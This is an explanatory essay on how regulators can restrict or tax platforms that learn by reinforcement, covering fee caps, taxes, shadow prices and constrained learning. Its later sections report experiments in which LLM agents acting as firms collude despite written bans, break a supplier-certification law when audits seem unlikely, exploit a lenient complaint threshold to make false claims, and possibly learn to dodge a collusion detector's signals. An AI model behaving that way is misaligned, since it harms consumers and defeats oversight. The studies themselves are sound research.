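# Restricting or Taxing a Profit-Maximising Learning Platform: What Each Can and Cannot Control

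## Platforms, learning agents and the two tools

A marketplace platform, such as Amazon, Uber or the American food-delivery company DoorDash, matches buyers with sellers or workers and charges for doing so. A government that wants to change the platform's behaviour has, broadly, two tools. A restriction forbids some of the platform's actions, for instance by capping a fee. A tax leaves every action open but changes how much each one earns. Both tools are harder to use when the platform runs on software that learns from experience which decisions are profitable, because the software keeps adjusting every decision the rule leaves open.

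### What a platform does and what it controls

Platforms make it easier to find a trading partner and to complete the trade. On a food delivery platform, for example, a diner can discover a restaurant she had never heard of and have a courier bring her the meal. But platforms are not neutral, as Ma (2026) points out in *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling*. The firm that runs the platform also sets the rules for trading on it, with its own profit in mind.

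Each side joins a platform to reach the other. Diners benefit when another restaurant signs up, and restaurants benefit when another diner does, but neither considers these benefits to others when deciding whether to join. The platform can account for them when it sets its fees. It may charge one side very little, or even lose money on it, because the other side will pay for access to many users on that side.

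Almost any market has buyers and sellers, so Rochet and Tirole (2005), in *Two-Sided Markets*, proposed a stricter test for calling a market two-sided. Suppose the platform charges the buyer b and the seller s on each transaction. The market is one-sided if the number of transactions depends only on the total, b + s. It is two-sided if moving part of the charge from one party to the other changes the number of transactions while the total stays fixed. Value-added tax fits the one-sided case because the price adjusts to compensate for whether the shop or the customer hands over the tax. On many platforms that adjustment fails. A card network may forbid merchants to add a surcharge for paying by card, and a website cannot easily collect a fraction of a cent from each visitor to cover a higher traffic charge.

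Joining fees also matter because they determine who is on the platform to trade. In Rochet and Tirole's example, American Express charges merchants for each purchase and cardholders once a year.

A platform has a few kinds of decisions, or levers. A registration fee is a fixed charge per period for using the platform, paid by buyers or sellers. A commission is the share of each sale that the seller hands over. Matching is the platform's choice of which seller to show a buyer, or which driver to send to a rider. Conditions of access determine who can trade through the platform and where, such as the radius within which a restaurant may deliver. Ma treats fees as indirect control over who meets whom and matching as direct control. The platform can also make money from matching by steering buyers towards products with higher margins, but sellers who lose traffic as a result may leave and stop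 paying fees.

Economists judge how these choices affect people by looking at surplus and welfare. A participant's surplus is what they gain after paying, and welfare is the sum of everyone's surplus and the platform's revenue. If a restaurant sells a $20 meal that costs $6 to make, a 25% commission gives the platform $5 and leaves the restaurant $9. A 15% commission gives the platform $3 and leaves the restaurant $11. Welfare is the same in both cases because the fee only moves money between parties whose gains are all counted in welfare. Fees change welfare when they change which trades happen, by keeping a buyer away or driving a restaurant out of business. A regulator therefore has to decide early whether it wants to divide the gains differently or increase them, since a rule can do one without the other.

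### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and feedback. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) explains it using the ride-hailing company Lyft. An agent (Lyft) takes an action (matching a driver to a rider), which affects the environment (the city, its drivers and its riders). The agent then receives a signal, such as a completed trip or its revenue, and uses that signal to improve its next decisions.

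The reward signal is a number that the designers define. The agent's observation is what it can see before acting, which is usually only part of the situation. A delivery platform, for example, has no record of the meals its customers collect in person. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards in successive periods and γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. Because later rewards still count, a trained policy may produce a worse result now in exchange for a better one later, for example by sending a driver to a district where riders will soon be waiting.

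A learning agent can control just one small part of a platform. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes software that tunes how DoorDash assigns couriers to orders. About every 20 seconds, the software takes in each store's number of outstanding deliveries, the typical wait of couriers at the counter and a measure of how scarce couriers are. It then picks one of five multipliers, from 0.8 to 1.2, for the weight that the assignment program gives to speed. The lower the multiplier, the more likely the program is to give one courier several orders at once instead of sending couriers separately. The reward penalises the regional averages of the time from order to doorstep and of the courier's time beyond what a direct trip would have taken.

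To learn which multiplier suits which conditions, the company first chose multipliers at random in a small sample of regions for about two days. It then collected two more days of data with a partly trained policy making half the choices. In a two-week experiment across about 4,000 regions, the finished policy raised the share of combined orders by about half a percentage point, from 47.5%, and cut courier time by roughly a second per delivery. Delivery times did not measurably change. The gains are small, but the system makes hundreds of millions of these choices a day.

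DoorDash's engineers in effect used both of the regulator's tools on their own software. They restricted it to five multipliers and adjusted its reward by testing different weights on delivery time and courier time. They chose weights that kept the policy from always combining orders or always favouring speed.

### How much platforms already leave to learning

The best evidence concerns matching. DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, assigns drivers by weighing the fare alongside a learned estimate of what a driver can expect to earn from each location for the rest of the day. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that driver income rose by 1.3% on average in a two-week test in five cities, with the gains in the larger cities and little or none in the smallest. DiDi later deployed the method at full scale in a major international city (*Reinforcement Learning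 in the Wild*, 2022). Lyft adopted a version that updates in real time and rolled it out everywhere in 2021; Azagirre and colleagues estimate that it adds more than $30 million a year in revenue. Uber runs a related system in over 400 cities, and its paper *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* reports that the system raised driver earnings by 0.52% and reduced rider cancellations by 2.2%.

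Lyft's system uses the driver's earnings as its reward, and DoorDash's reward includes no monetary term. A platform that trains a learning system directly on its own profit is therefore a simplification of current practice, although companies presumably choose these substitutes because they expect them to be profitable.

Evidence on prices is thinner. From July 2018 the Chinese marketplace Tmall used reinforcement learning to set the prices of thousands of products in field experiments, usually with revenue per visitor as the reward. In one experiment, during a clearance season for 500 luxury items, Rawat reports that profit per visitor stayed positive under the learned prices, while similar goods priced by people sold at a loss. These were prices of goods, not the platform's own fees. *A Framework for Multi-stage Bonus Allocation in meal delivery Platform* (2022) describes a five-city test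 in which Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, calculated a separate courier bonus for each order within milliseconds. Its program optimised against past data and did not use reinforcement learning.

The most telling case for fees themselves is Uber in Britain. Until 2023 Uber took a fixed percentage of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. It then introduced "dynamic" pricing, under which the rider's fare and the driver's pay vary independently, so Uber's share differs from trip to trip. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of 258 drivers, covering 1.5 million trips, and finds that the median share had risen to 29%. On some trips it passed 50%, and on others Uber paid the driver more than the rider had paid Uber. An algorithm clearly sets these shares, but Uber has not disclosed enough about it to establish whether it learns by reinforcement.

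*From Confounding to Learning* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2026) studies how a platform could learn its best fee. The platform sees only the prices and quantities of completed trades, which mix the behaviour of buyers with that of sellers. The proposed method uses the platform's own past fees to isolate buyers' behaviour. Because the platform commits to each fee before the unpredictable part of demand is known, the changes in sales that follow fee changes reveal how buyers respond. Where supply is very steady, the platform has to add small random variations to the fee to learn anything. The method has a mathematical guarantee and has been tested on historical data from Lyft and the delivery company Talabat, but it has not been deployed live.

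So platforms already use learned matching, but learned commissions exist mostly in models. Rawat cautions that field uses of reinforcement learning in business are rare and seldom well documented. Firms have little reason to publish how they set their fees, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence about whether they use learning to do it. Whether they do may not matter much for the argument about rules. A pricing team that tries different fees and keeps the profitable ones will respond to a rule in the same direction as a learning system, but more slowly and adjusting fewer things at a time.

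### The regulator's problem

A setting a specifies every fee the platform charges, its matching rule and its conditions of access. The action space A is the set of all settings the platform is able and allowed to choose. The platform's profit from a setting, once buyers and sellers have reacted to it, is π(a). An unregulated platform chooses the a in A with the highest π(a).

A restriction replaces the platform's set of possible settings, A, with a smaller set A′, and the platform maximises profit π(a) over A′. A tax keeps A but replaces π(a) with π(a) − T(a), where T(a) is the tax due under setting a. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated platform by reinforcement learning in *Platform Behavior under Market Shocks*, and they make the same distinction between taxes, which change the reward, and caps, which narrow the action space.

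In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a decision and followers respond after seeing it. Here the regulator leads and the platform follows. The platform in turn leads its buyers and sellers, who decide whether to join and whom to trade with. Solving the game means working backwards, first finding how users respond to each platform setting, then which setting the platform prefers given those responses, and finally which rule the regulator should pick.

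Suppose a platform controls only its fee of f dollars per sale, has no costs, and makes 20 − f sales. Its profit, f(20 − f), is highest at a fee of $10, which brings ten sales and $100. If the regulator caps the fee at $6, the platform charges $6, sales rise to 14 and profit falls to $84. If the regulator instead taxes each sale at $4, the platform maximises (f − 4)(20 − f) by raising its fee to $12. Sales drop to eight and the treasury collects $32. A regulator who wants cheaper trade would therefore do better with the cap than with this tax. A tax that climbed steeply with the fee would push the fee down, so the result depends on the shape of T as well as its size.

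Real platforms can adjust more than one fee or term, so the effect of a cap depends on whether the market is two-sided. Suppose the $6 cap covers only what sellers pay, and the platform may charge buyers as it likes. In a one-sided market, where only the total fee matters, it would charge sellers $6 and buyers $4 and still make ten sales and $100, as it did before the cap. In a two-sided market, the split between sellers and buyers also matters, so the cap does change the outcome, though not necessarily in the way the regulator intended. When Jersey City capped commissions at 10%, Wang and colleagues note, Uber Eats responded the next day with a $3 delivery fee for customers and a smaller delivery radius for restaurants.

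A learning platform can reach the same result as a deliberate evader without intending to evade. Its training objective includes the reward and the permitted actions, but not the purpose of a rule. When a rule changes the reward or the permitted actions, further training favours the permitted settings that now earn the highest reward. DoorDash's four days of data collection give some idea of how quickly this could happen for a narrow decision. It would take longer for fees that users respond to over months.

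For any rule, it helps to ask separately whether the platform obeys it, what else the platform changes, and whether the intended outcome follows. For example, across the British Uber trips that Binns and colleagues examined, Uber's mean share of fares stayed at 25% after it introduced dynamic pricing, so it would have complied with a law capping the average share at 25%. But it took larger shares of the more expensive fares, and the amount it kept per hour that drivers spent on trips rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. Drivers' average hourly pay, including waiting time and adjusted for inflation, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. The audit does not establish how much of that fall the new pricing caused, because demand and the number of drivers were also changing, but a cap on the average share would not have prevented it.

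## When a tax can do the work of a restriction, and when it cannot

We can work out exactly when a tax and a cap lead to the same result, and how a rule on one fee affects the other, by looking at a platform with just two fees.

### One platform, two fees

Suppose a platform charges the buyer b dollars and the seller s dollars for each match, and each match costs it $2 to arrange. At those fees 10 − b buyers and 10 − s sellers take part, and every buyer trades once with every seller. The platform's profit per period is

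(b + s − 2)(10 − b)(10 − s).

Raising the buyer fee slightly earns the platform more on every match but drives some buyers away. The two effects cancel when the margin per match, b + s − 2, equals 10 − b, which gives b = (12 − s)/2. The same reasoning for the other side's fee gives s = (12 − b)/2. Both equations hold only at b = s = 4, where the platform earns $6 on each of 36 matches, for a total of $216.

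The equation b = (12 − s)/2 also predicts that when a rule lowers only the seller fee, s, the platform will raise the buyer fee, b, by 50 cents for each dollar of the cut. Each buyer now brings in less money from sellers, so the platform has less reason to keep the buyer fee low. Economists call this the see-saw effect.

A 20% tax on the platform's whole profit does not change the fee for buyers or sellers. The platform keeps 80% of whatever it earns, so the setting that maximises profit before the tax also maximises it after. The treasury collects $43.20. The fees also stay the same at any other rate below 100%, provided that the tax falls on true profit and the platform cannot move that profit elsewhere. Real digital taxes seldom meet these conditions.

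A 20% tax on revenue from seller fees alone works differently, because the platform keeps 80 cents of a seller's dollar and all of a buyer's. It now maximises (b + 0.8s − 2)(10 − b)(10 − s), so it cuts the seller fee to $3.33 and raises the buyer fee to $4.67. The total fee is still $8, but this is a coincidence of the 20% rate; at 40%, the seller fee would be $2.22 and the buyer fee $5.33, for a total of $7.56. The market is two-sided by Rochet and Tirole's test, because at the 20% rate matches fall slightly, from 36 to 35.6, while the total fee stays the same.

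If the regulator instead caps the seller fee at $1, the platform charges sellers $1 and raises the buyer fee to $5.50. If the regulator caps both fees at $3, the platform charges $3 on each side and makes 49 matches.

| Rule | Buyer fee | Seller fee | Matches | Platform keeps | Tax paid | Buyers' surplus | Sellers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.00 | $4.00 | 36.0 | $216.0 | 0 | $108.0 | $108.0 |
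| 20% tax on profit | $4.00 | $4.00 | 36.0 | $172.8 | $43.2 | $108.0 | $108.0 |
| 20% tax on seller-fee revenue | $4.67 | $3.33 | 35.6 | $189.6 | $23.7 | $94.8 | $118.5 |
| Seller fee at most $1 | $5.50 | $1.00 | 40.5 | $182.3 | 0 | $91.1 | $182.3 |
| Both fees at most $3 | $3.00 | $3.00 | 49.0 | $196.0 | 0 | $171.5 | $171.5 |

The surplus columns assume that buyers' and sellers' values for a match are each spread evenly between $0 and $10, so the average participating buyer gains (10 − b)/2 per match.

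Capping the seller fee increases the number of matches and lowers the total fee to $6.50, but it leaves buyers worse off than they would be with no rule. Capping both fees leaves buyers much better off, and the platform with a higher profit, than capping the seller fee alone. Sellers do slightly better when only their own fee is capped, so they would have reason to lobby for that rule, although it produces less total welfare ($456 against $539).

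### The charge that copies a cap

How much would the platform pay to loosen the $1 cap? If it has to charge sellers s and then picks the best buyer fee, its profit is

V(s) = ((8 + s)/2)² (10 − s),

which rises at the rate V′(s) = ¾(8 + s)(4 − s). At s = 1 that rate is 20.25, so raising the cap by ten cents would earn the platform about $2 more per period. This rate is the shadow price of the cap.

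Suppose the regulator replaces the cap with a tax of $20.25 per period for each dollar by which the platform's seller fee exceeds $1. Raising the fee above $1 would then reduce the platform's after-tax profit, because the extra profit per dollar is less than the tax and keeps shrinking as the fee rises. Lowering the fee below $1 would lose profit without saving any tax. The platform therefore chooses s = 1 and b = 5.5, as it did under the cap, and pays no tax. Buyers still pay $5.50, so the tax has the same side effect as the cap. Each of the two $3 caps has a shadow price of $21, so taxing each fee at $21 per dollar above $3 would have the same effect as that pair of caps.

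Other taxes can also bring the seller fee to $1, but with different consequences. A charge of $20.25 on every dollar of the seller fee, starting from zero, would do so but collect $20.25 from the platform each period. A percentage tax on seller-fee revenue would need a rate of about 53%. It would push the buyer fee to $5.76, higher than under the cap, because the platform would still owe tax on every match.

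The regulator needs only the $1 figure to write the cap. It needs a different figure to write the charge, $20.25 per dollar, which depends on the platform's costs, how many buyers and sellers leave at each fee, and how the platform will reset the buyer fee. Setting the charge too high does no harm, since the platform keeps the seller fee at $1. A charge that is too low is harmful because the platform then raises the seller fee, for example to $2 when the charge is $15 per dollar.

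The correct charge also depends on market conditions. If the market doubles in size, so that each pair of fees brings twice as many matches, the shadow price doubles too, and the old charge lets the seller fee rise to $2.74. The regulator can avoid this problem by charging per match. The platform makes 40.5 matches at the cap, so 50 cents per match for each dollar of the seller fee above $1 comes to the same $20.25, and that rate stays correct however large the market grows. But if sellers become more willing to take part, so that 12 − s of them join instead of 10 − s, the 50-cent charge would let the seller fee rise to $2.33.

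A cap holds the fee at $1 through all of these changes. But to judge whether $1 is still the right level, the regulator needs much the same information it needed to set the charge.

### Choosing before the costs are known

Weitzman (1974) makes the general point in *Prices vs. Quantities* that finding the right price takes the same information as finding the right quantity, and a regulator that knows everything can use either. The choice matters when the regulator has to commit to a price or a quantity while still unsure of the costs.

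In Weitzman's model, a producer supplies an amount q of something desirable, such as clean air, with benefit B(q) and cost C(q). Marginal benefit has a negative slope, B″, and marginal cost has a positive slope, C″. The regulator's estimate of marginal cost has an error with variance σ². Under a quantity order, output stays fixed regardless of the error. Under a price, the producer adjusts output until marginal cost equals the price, so if marginal cost is higher than expected by α, output falls by α/C″.

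This flexibility saves σ²/(2C″) on average, because the producer makes less when making more is expensive. But output now varies, and when the benefit curve bends, the losses from too little outweigh the gains from too much. That costs −σ²B″/(2C″²) on average. The net advantage of the price is

Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″) = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

The price is better when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and the quantity is better when marginal benefit is steeper.

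In the two-fee example, q is the cut in the seller fee below $4, and the cost of a cut is the profit the platform loses. At a seller fee of $1, the slope of marginal cost, C″, is 4.5. Suppose the regulator's estimate of marginal cost is typically off by $4.50. A plain charge on every dollar of the fee then typically misses the target by $1. If the value of further cuts to sellers and buyers declines gently, with B″ = −2, the charge does better than the cap by $1.25 per period. If many restaurants would close once the fee passed a certain point, the benefit curve would bend sharply there, and with B″ = −9 the cap does better by $2.25 per period.

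Platforms differ from Weitzman's polluters in ways that mostly favour caps. A price has an advantage when it covers many producers with independent costs, because it shifts production to those with lower costs. A single dominant platform offers no such gain. Weitzman also shows that a cap does better when marginal costs and marginal benefits rise together. That seems likely here, because a busy season could increase both the profit from a high seller fee and the harm it does. A platform facing a fixed charge would then raise the fee just when restraint was most valuable.

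Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, considers several cities or countries that regulate the same activity. He finds that, as long as their uncertainties are independent, each can still use the original comparison of slopes to choose between a tax and a restriction, without considering which the others choose.

The formula compares one fixed price with one fixed quantity. Weitzman mentions a two-tier price but sets it aside as too complicated. The charge that starts at $1 is a two-tier price, and it works as a cap if the regulator deliberately sets it too high. Weitzman also notes that the choice between price and quantity would stop mattering if the regulator could revise its number continually and producers reacted at once. Software can come close to meeting these conditions, although no legislature works this way.

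### When the learner has to meet a requirement

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which assumes that the next state of the environment depends only on its current state and the learner's action. In a constrained Markov decision process, the learner also collects quantities other than the main reward, and its policy must keep the expected total of each quantity i at or above a set level cᵢ. If V₀(μ) is the expected main reward under a policy μ, and Vᵢ(μ) is the expected total of quantity i, the learner maximises V₀(μ) subject to Vᵢ(μ) ≥ cᵢ for every i.

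An ordinary learning algorithm handles one reward and no requirements, so engineers usually fold the requirements into the reward. The result is the Lagrangian,

L(μ, λ) = V₀(μ) + Σ λᵢ (Vᵢ(μ) − cᵢ).

Each multiplier λᵢ sets the penalty for falling short of requirement i. This again replaces a restriction with a tax, now for a learner that acts over many periods.

For any nonnegative multipliers, the Lagrangian's maximum is at least as high as the best result the learner can reach while meeting the requirements. Even the multipliers that make this upper bound as low as possible might leave a difference, called the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and at least one policy meets every requirement with room to spare.

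The proof describes each policy by the share of time it spends on each combination of state and action, with later periods counting for less. Every total is a weighted sum of these shares, and for any two policies there is a third whose shares are their average. So if one policy meets a loose requirement and another meets a tight one, some policy meets the requirement halfway between and earns at least the average of their rewards. As the requirement tightens, the best achievable reward therefore falls along a concave curve, meaning one that never bends upward. At every point on such a curve, a straight line touches it from above, and the slope of that line is the shadow price.

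Suppose the two-fee platform's software can set the seller fee only at $0 or $4, and a rule requires an average seller fee of at most $1. With the best buyer fee in each case, the platform earns $160 in a period at $0 and $216 in a period at $4. Its best permitted policy is to charge $0 three-quarters of the time and $4 the rest, for an average profit of $174. If a tax per dollar of seller fee replaces the rule, the platform always charges $4 when the tax is below $14 and always charges $0 when it is above $14. At exactly $14, both fees earn the same after tax, so the platform has no reason to prefer the required mixture to any other. The $14 tax gives the correct value of the constrained problem, $174, as the theorem guarantees, but it does not lead the platform to the solution.

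*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a patrolling agent. The agent moves between a base and two regions, and has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much as possible at the base. Tossing a coin at every step solves the problem, but no fixed rewards single out the right behaviour. Suppose time at the base earns a reward of 1 and time in each region earns a fixed reward. If both regional rewards are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which is too much to meet both requirements. If one is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same.

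The solution is to keep changing the weights, called multipliers. After each stretch of time, a multiplier goes up if the agent fell short of its requirement and down if it did more than enough. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train one policy that takes the current multipliers as part of its observation, then keep updating them while it runs. They prove that this method meets every requirement in the long run and gets close to the best possible reward. In the patrolling example, the policy switches between never staying in a region and always staying there, and over time it spends an average of exactly a third of its time there.

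A regulator could imitate the method by adjusting a charge every three months based on the platform's recent average. This would achieve the required average, but the platform's behaviour would not be steady. In the example above, sellers would still pay $4 for a quarter of the time. The platform may also respond late. In one simulation, the learner had to retrain each time the multiplier changed, and its policy switched about 8,000 training rounds after the multiplier passed the critical value.

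A tax can also depend on the platform's record. If the regulator charges, at the end of a year, more than $14 for each dollar by which the average fee exceeded $1, the platform's best plan is to average exactly $1. The software must then track its running average, because the best fee today depends on past fees. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) presents a similar learner, which observes its running balance on the requirement and incurs a bounded penalty as the balance worsens. An earlier design imposed an infinite penalty once the balance turned negative.

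The zero-gap theorem also assumes that the environment follows one fixed set of probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the requirement must hold in every environment within a range, and the gap is positive unless the range shrinks to a single environment. A regulator that wants a rule to hold in bad years as well as good ones faces this harder case. Even where the theorem applies, stating the requirement directly is often much easier than finding the right weights. Paternain and colleagues warn that the relation between a weight and the resulting behaviour is far from simple, and that finding the right weights by hand can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

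### Removing an action or punishing it

The shadow-price argument assumes that the platform knows in advance what the charge will cost it, but a reinforcement learner usually learns this by taking actions that incur the charge.

To keep a learner away from certain actions, programmers can penalise or mask them. In common training methods, a neural network gives every action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Masking replaces a forbidden action's score with a huge negative number, so its probability is practically zero. If four actions start at 25% each and the programmer masks one, the other three rise to about 33% each. Training doesn't adjust the masked score, so the learner finds out nothing about that action.

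*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compared masking invalid actions with penalising them in a simple strategy game, where the agent directed a worker to harvest resources. Many possible orders were invalid, such as those addressed to an empty square. A random choice of unit was valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and about 0.3% of the time on the largest. With masking, agents solved the task, defined as reaching a score of 40, on all four map sizes. With penalties, they solved it only on the smallest map, and only when the penalty was 0.01 points. On the larger maps, no penalty produced an average score above 1.

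A larger penalty, of a full point, stopped the agents from giving invalid orders on the smallest map, but they also never learned to harvest anything. They were penalised so often and so early that they stopped exploring.

This experiment probably overstates the problem for platforms. Most of the game's possible orders were invalid, while a fee rule forbids only part of a range and leaves a pricing system plenty of legal fees to try. The invalid orders also earned nothing, whereas a forbidden fee is usually one that the platform would like to charge. The more serious difficulty for a regulator is that its penalties are rare. If it detects 1% of violations, a system that tries the forbidden fee 100 times has a 37% chance of never being fined. Such a system would learn from its own data that the forbidden fee is profitable. A company can avoid this by programming the expected fine into the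 reward, but the system's behaviour then depends on the company's estimate of the fine rather than the fine itself.

Masks have a weakness too, because an agent does not learn to avoid actions it was never able to take. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average score fell to 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the largest, and the agents tried to give orders to invalid units dozens of times per game. A temporary fee cap would leave a learning platform in a similar state. When the cap lapses, the software will not have learned to avoid the higher fee, and further training will lead it back to that fee if it is more profitable.

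A mask also has to identify the forbidden action before the learner takes it. A program can check in advance whether a fee exceeds a cap, but not whether a ranking of sellers will lower their incomes.

### Paying learners to change course

A regulator can also pay for good behaviour. In what researchers call policy teaching, someone changes a learner's rewards so that it settles on a policy chosen in advance. The cost depends on what the learner would otherwise do.

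The two-fee platform's profit is $216 per period without a rule and $182.25 with a seller fee of $1. A regulator that pays the platform to charge the lower fee must therefore pay at least $33.75 in every period it wants the fee to last. The threat of a charge achieves the same fee at no cost to the treasury, because the platform bears the $33.75 itself.

Payments can be much smaller when several learners are stuck in a bad arrangement that none of them wants to leave on its own. Suppose two delivery platforms would both earn more if each let restaurants take their customer ratings to the other, but the first to open up in this way would lose business. Both staying closed and both opening up are equilibria, meaning that neither platform can gain by changing on its own. A regulator could promise to compensate a platform that opens up while its rival stays closed, and it would owe nothing once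 both had opened.

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a general method. It assumes only that the players have no regret, which means that any shortfall between a player's average reward and what the best single strategy, chosen with hindsight, would have earned shrinks to zero over time. Many learning algorithms guarantee this. With every player's reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the regulator pays a player who follows the target a small bonus α, plus 1 if anyone else deviates. Following the target is then the best choice whatever the others do, and when everyone follows it, the regulator pays each player only α.

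If the regulator sets α according to how long the game will last, the average payment shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The total payment still grows without limit, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it must. If the total budget were fixed, learners could pass up every bonus, and the effect of that loss on their average regret would vanish as the game got longer.

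The method costs little only because the target is already an equilibrium. A single dominant platform has no rival to coordinate with, and the $33.75 never shrinks because the platform's only equilibrium is the setting that maximises its own profit.

What the regulator can see also matters. In games where players move in sequence, a regulator that sees only what happened, and not what each player would have done in other circumstances, cannot always steer the players with payments below a fixed limit. It may have to offer very large rewards in situations that seldom arise. Zhang and colleagues show that steering is still possible if individual payments can grow over time, but it is slower, with a rate of T^(−1/8). Regulators of real platforms are nearly always in this position, since they see the fees a platform charged but not what it would have charged under other conditions.

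### Telling agents the rule, or fining them

In 2026, several groups ran market experiments in which large language models, the systems behind chatbots, acted as firms. Unlike the learners described so far, these agents adapt without retraining, by reading the market's history and their own notes. They can also read rules, so an experimenter can forbid an action by writing the rule in their instructions. This is weaker than a restriction because the agents can still take the forbidden action and earn the same reward.

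In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents ran competing firms that sold the same two products. The firms chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Agents in this setting tend to divide the market, with each firm specialising in one product. The experiment had three versions, each with 90 runs across six combinations of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agents faced no rule in the first version, and in the second their instructions forbade collusion and market division. In the third, a program checked the firms' output for signs of collusion and issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions from the market.

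The researchers graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The average was 3.10 with no rule, 3.02 with the written ban and 1.82 with sanctions. Collusion was severe in 50% of runs with no rule, 44% with the ban and 6% with sanctions. For pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents, average collusion was higher with the ban (3.60) than with no rule (2.93). Sanctions lowered the average for all six combinations, but the agents did not comply from the start. The program issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and only nine of the 90 runs needed no enforcement.

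The paper's condition for deterrence is pS ≥ Δπ, meaning that the probability of a sanction times its size must be at least the extra profit from colluding. The two-fee platform gains $33.75 per period by ignoring the $1 cap and charging $4. If the regulator catches it one time in ten, the fine must be at least $337.50.

These results are good evidence that a written ban alone does little, but weaker evidence about why the sanctions worked. Agents in the third version also received a notice every round with their current status, the penalties and advice on how to recover, so they had more information as well as different payoffs. The program also looked for the same signs of specialisation and concentration that the researchers used to grade collusion, so agents could have learned to avoid those signs in particular. No version made collusive output impossible, so the experiment compares sanctions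 with instructions, not with an enforced restriction.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested a similar contrast with prices. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for 300 periods, in 21 runs for each of two sets of instructions. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. The price ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs when the instructions stressed protecting long-run profit, and in 29% when they mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. A written warning lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level. Adding a third seller that priced at random had the strongest effect, and it involved neither a ban nor a penalty.

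Garra modelled the damages on work by the economist Joseph Harrington. In Harrington's theory, a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower that price.

How a penalty rises with violations also affects honesty. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studied agents that can make false claims about the goods they sell. The penalty scheme forgives a small number of complaints, and the experimenters told one seller to exploit that tolerance. Harm to consumers stayed between 0.24 and 0.35 on the paper's scale when the penalty rose continuously with excess complaints. It reached 0.52 to 0.71 when the penalty applied only after complaints crossed a threshold, because the seller kept profiting between penalties.

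Announcing a penalty can also reduce compliance. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked 12 models to act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The law required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions stated the requirement but no penalty, ten of the models complied every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B. Five models still complied every time.

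Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of Israeli day-care centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price for staying late. A weak fine may likewise have led some models to treat compliance as a calculation rather than a duty. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash complied only 18% of the time when the instructions described the rule as optional but warned of a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, even though compliance was the cheaper choice. The wording of the rule evidently affected its behaviour more than the sums did. Ignorance of the rule explains little, since the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning in 96% of more than 6,000 violations across the study.

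How often an agent breaks rules depends heavily on which model the company uses. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models on economic tasks and found violation rates from 8.5% to 40.6%. *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, fines agents that trade without the required approvals. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 incurred no fines, while MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines. The experiment had no version without fines, so it cannot show whether they deterred any agents, but they did not stop the weaker models from committing violations.

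A sanction changes an agent's behaviour only if it reduces something the agent is trying to get. In a simulated society described in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. It had been instructed to create conflict, and it treated each report against it as more conflict. A profit-maximising platform is easier to deter because a fine reduces its profit, provided that the fine is included in the reward its software learns from.

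## A simulated platform economy

In the two-fee model, the platform has no history, users cannot trade elsewhere, and sellers cannot go out of business. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Study Platform Economies under Market Shocks*, built a model without these simplifications to study what a platform that learns to maximise revenue would do during a crisis such as the Covid-19 lockdowns, and which rules would improve the outcome. Wang and colleagues published the final version in 2023, and Ma restated the model and its results in a Harvard thesis in 2026.

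### Two buyers and two sellers

Wang and colleagues start with an example small enough to solve by hand. Two sellers stand on a line, Seller 1 at position 0 and Seller 2 at position 2. Buyers place requests at points on the same line, and the closer a request is to a seller, the better that seller can meet it. For a small number ε, such as 0.1, Buyer 1 places m requests at ε, right beside Seller 1, and m more at 1 + ε, slightly nearer to Seller 2 than to Seller 1. Buyer 2 places 2m requests at 3 + ε, on the far side of Seller 2.

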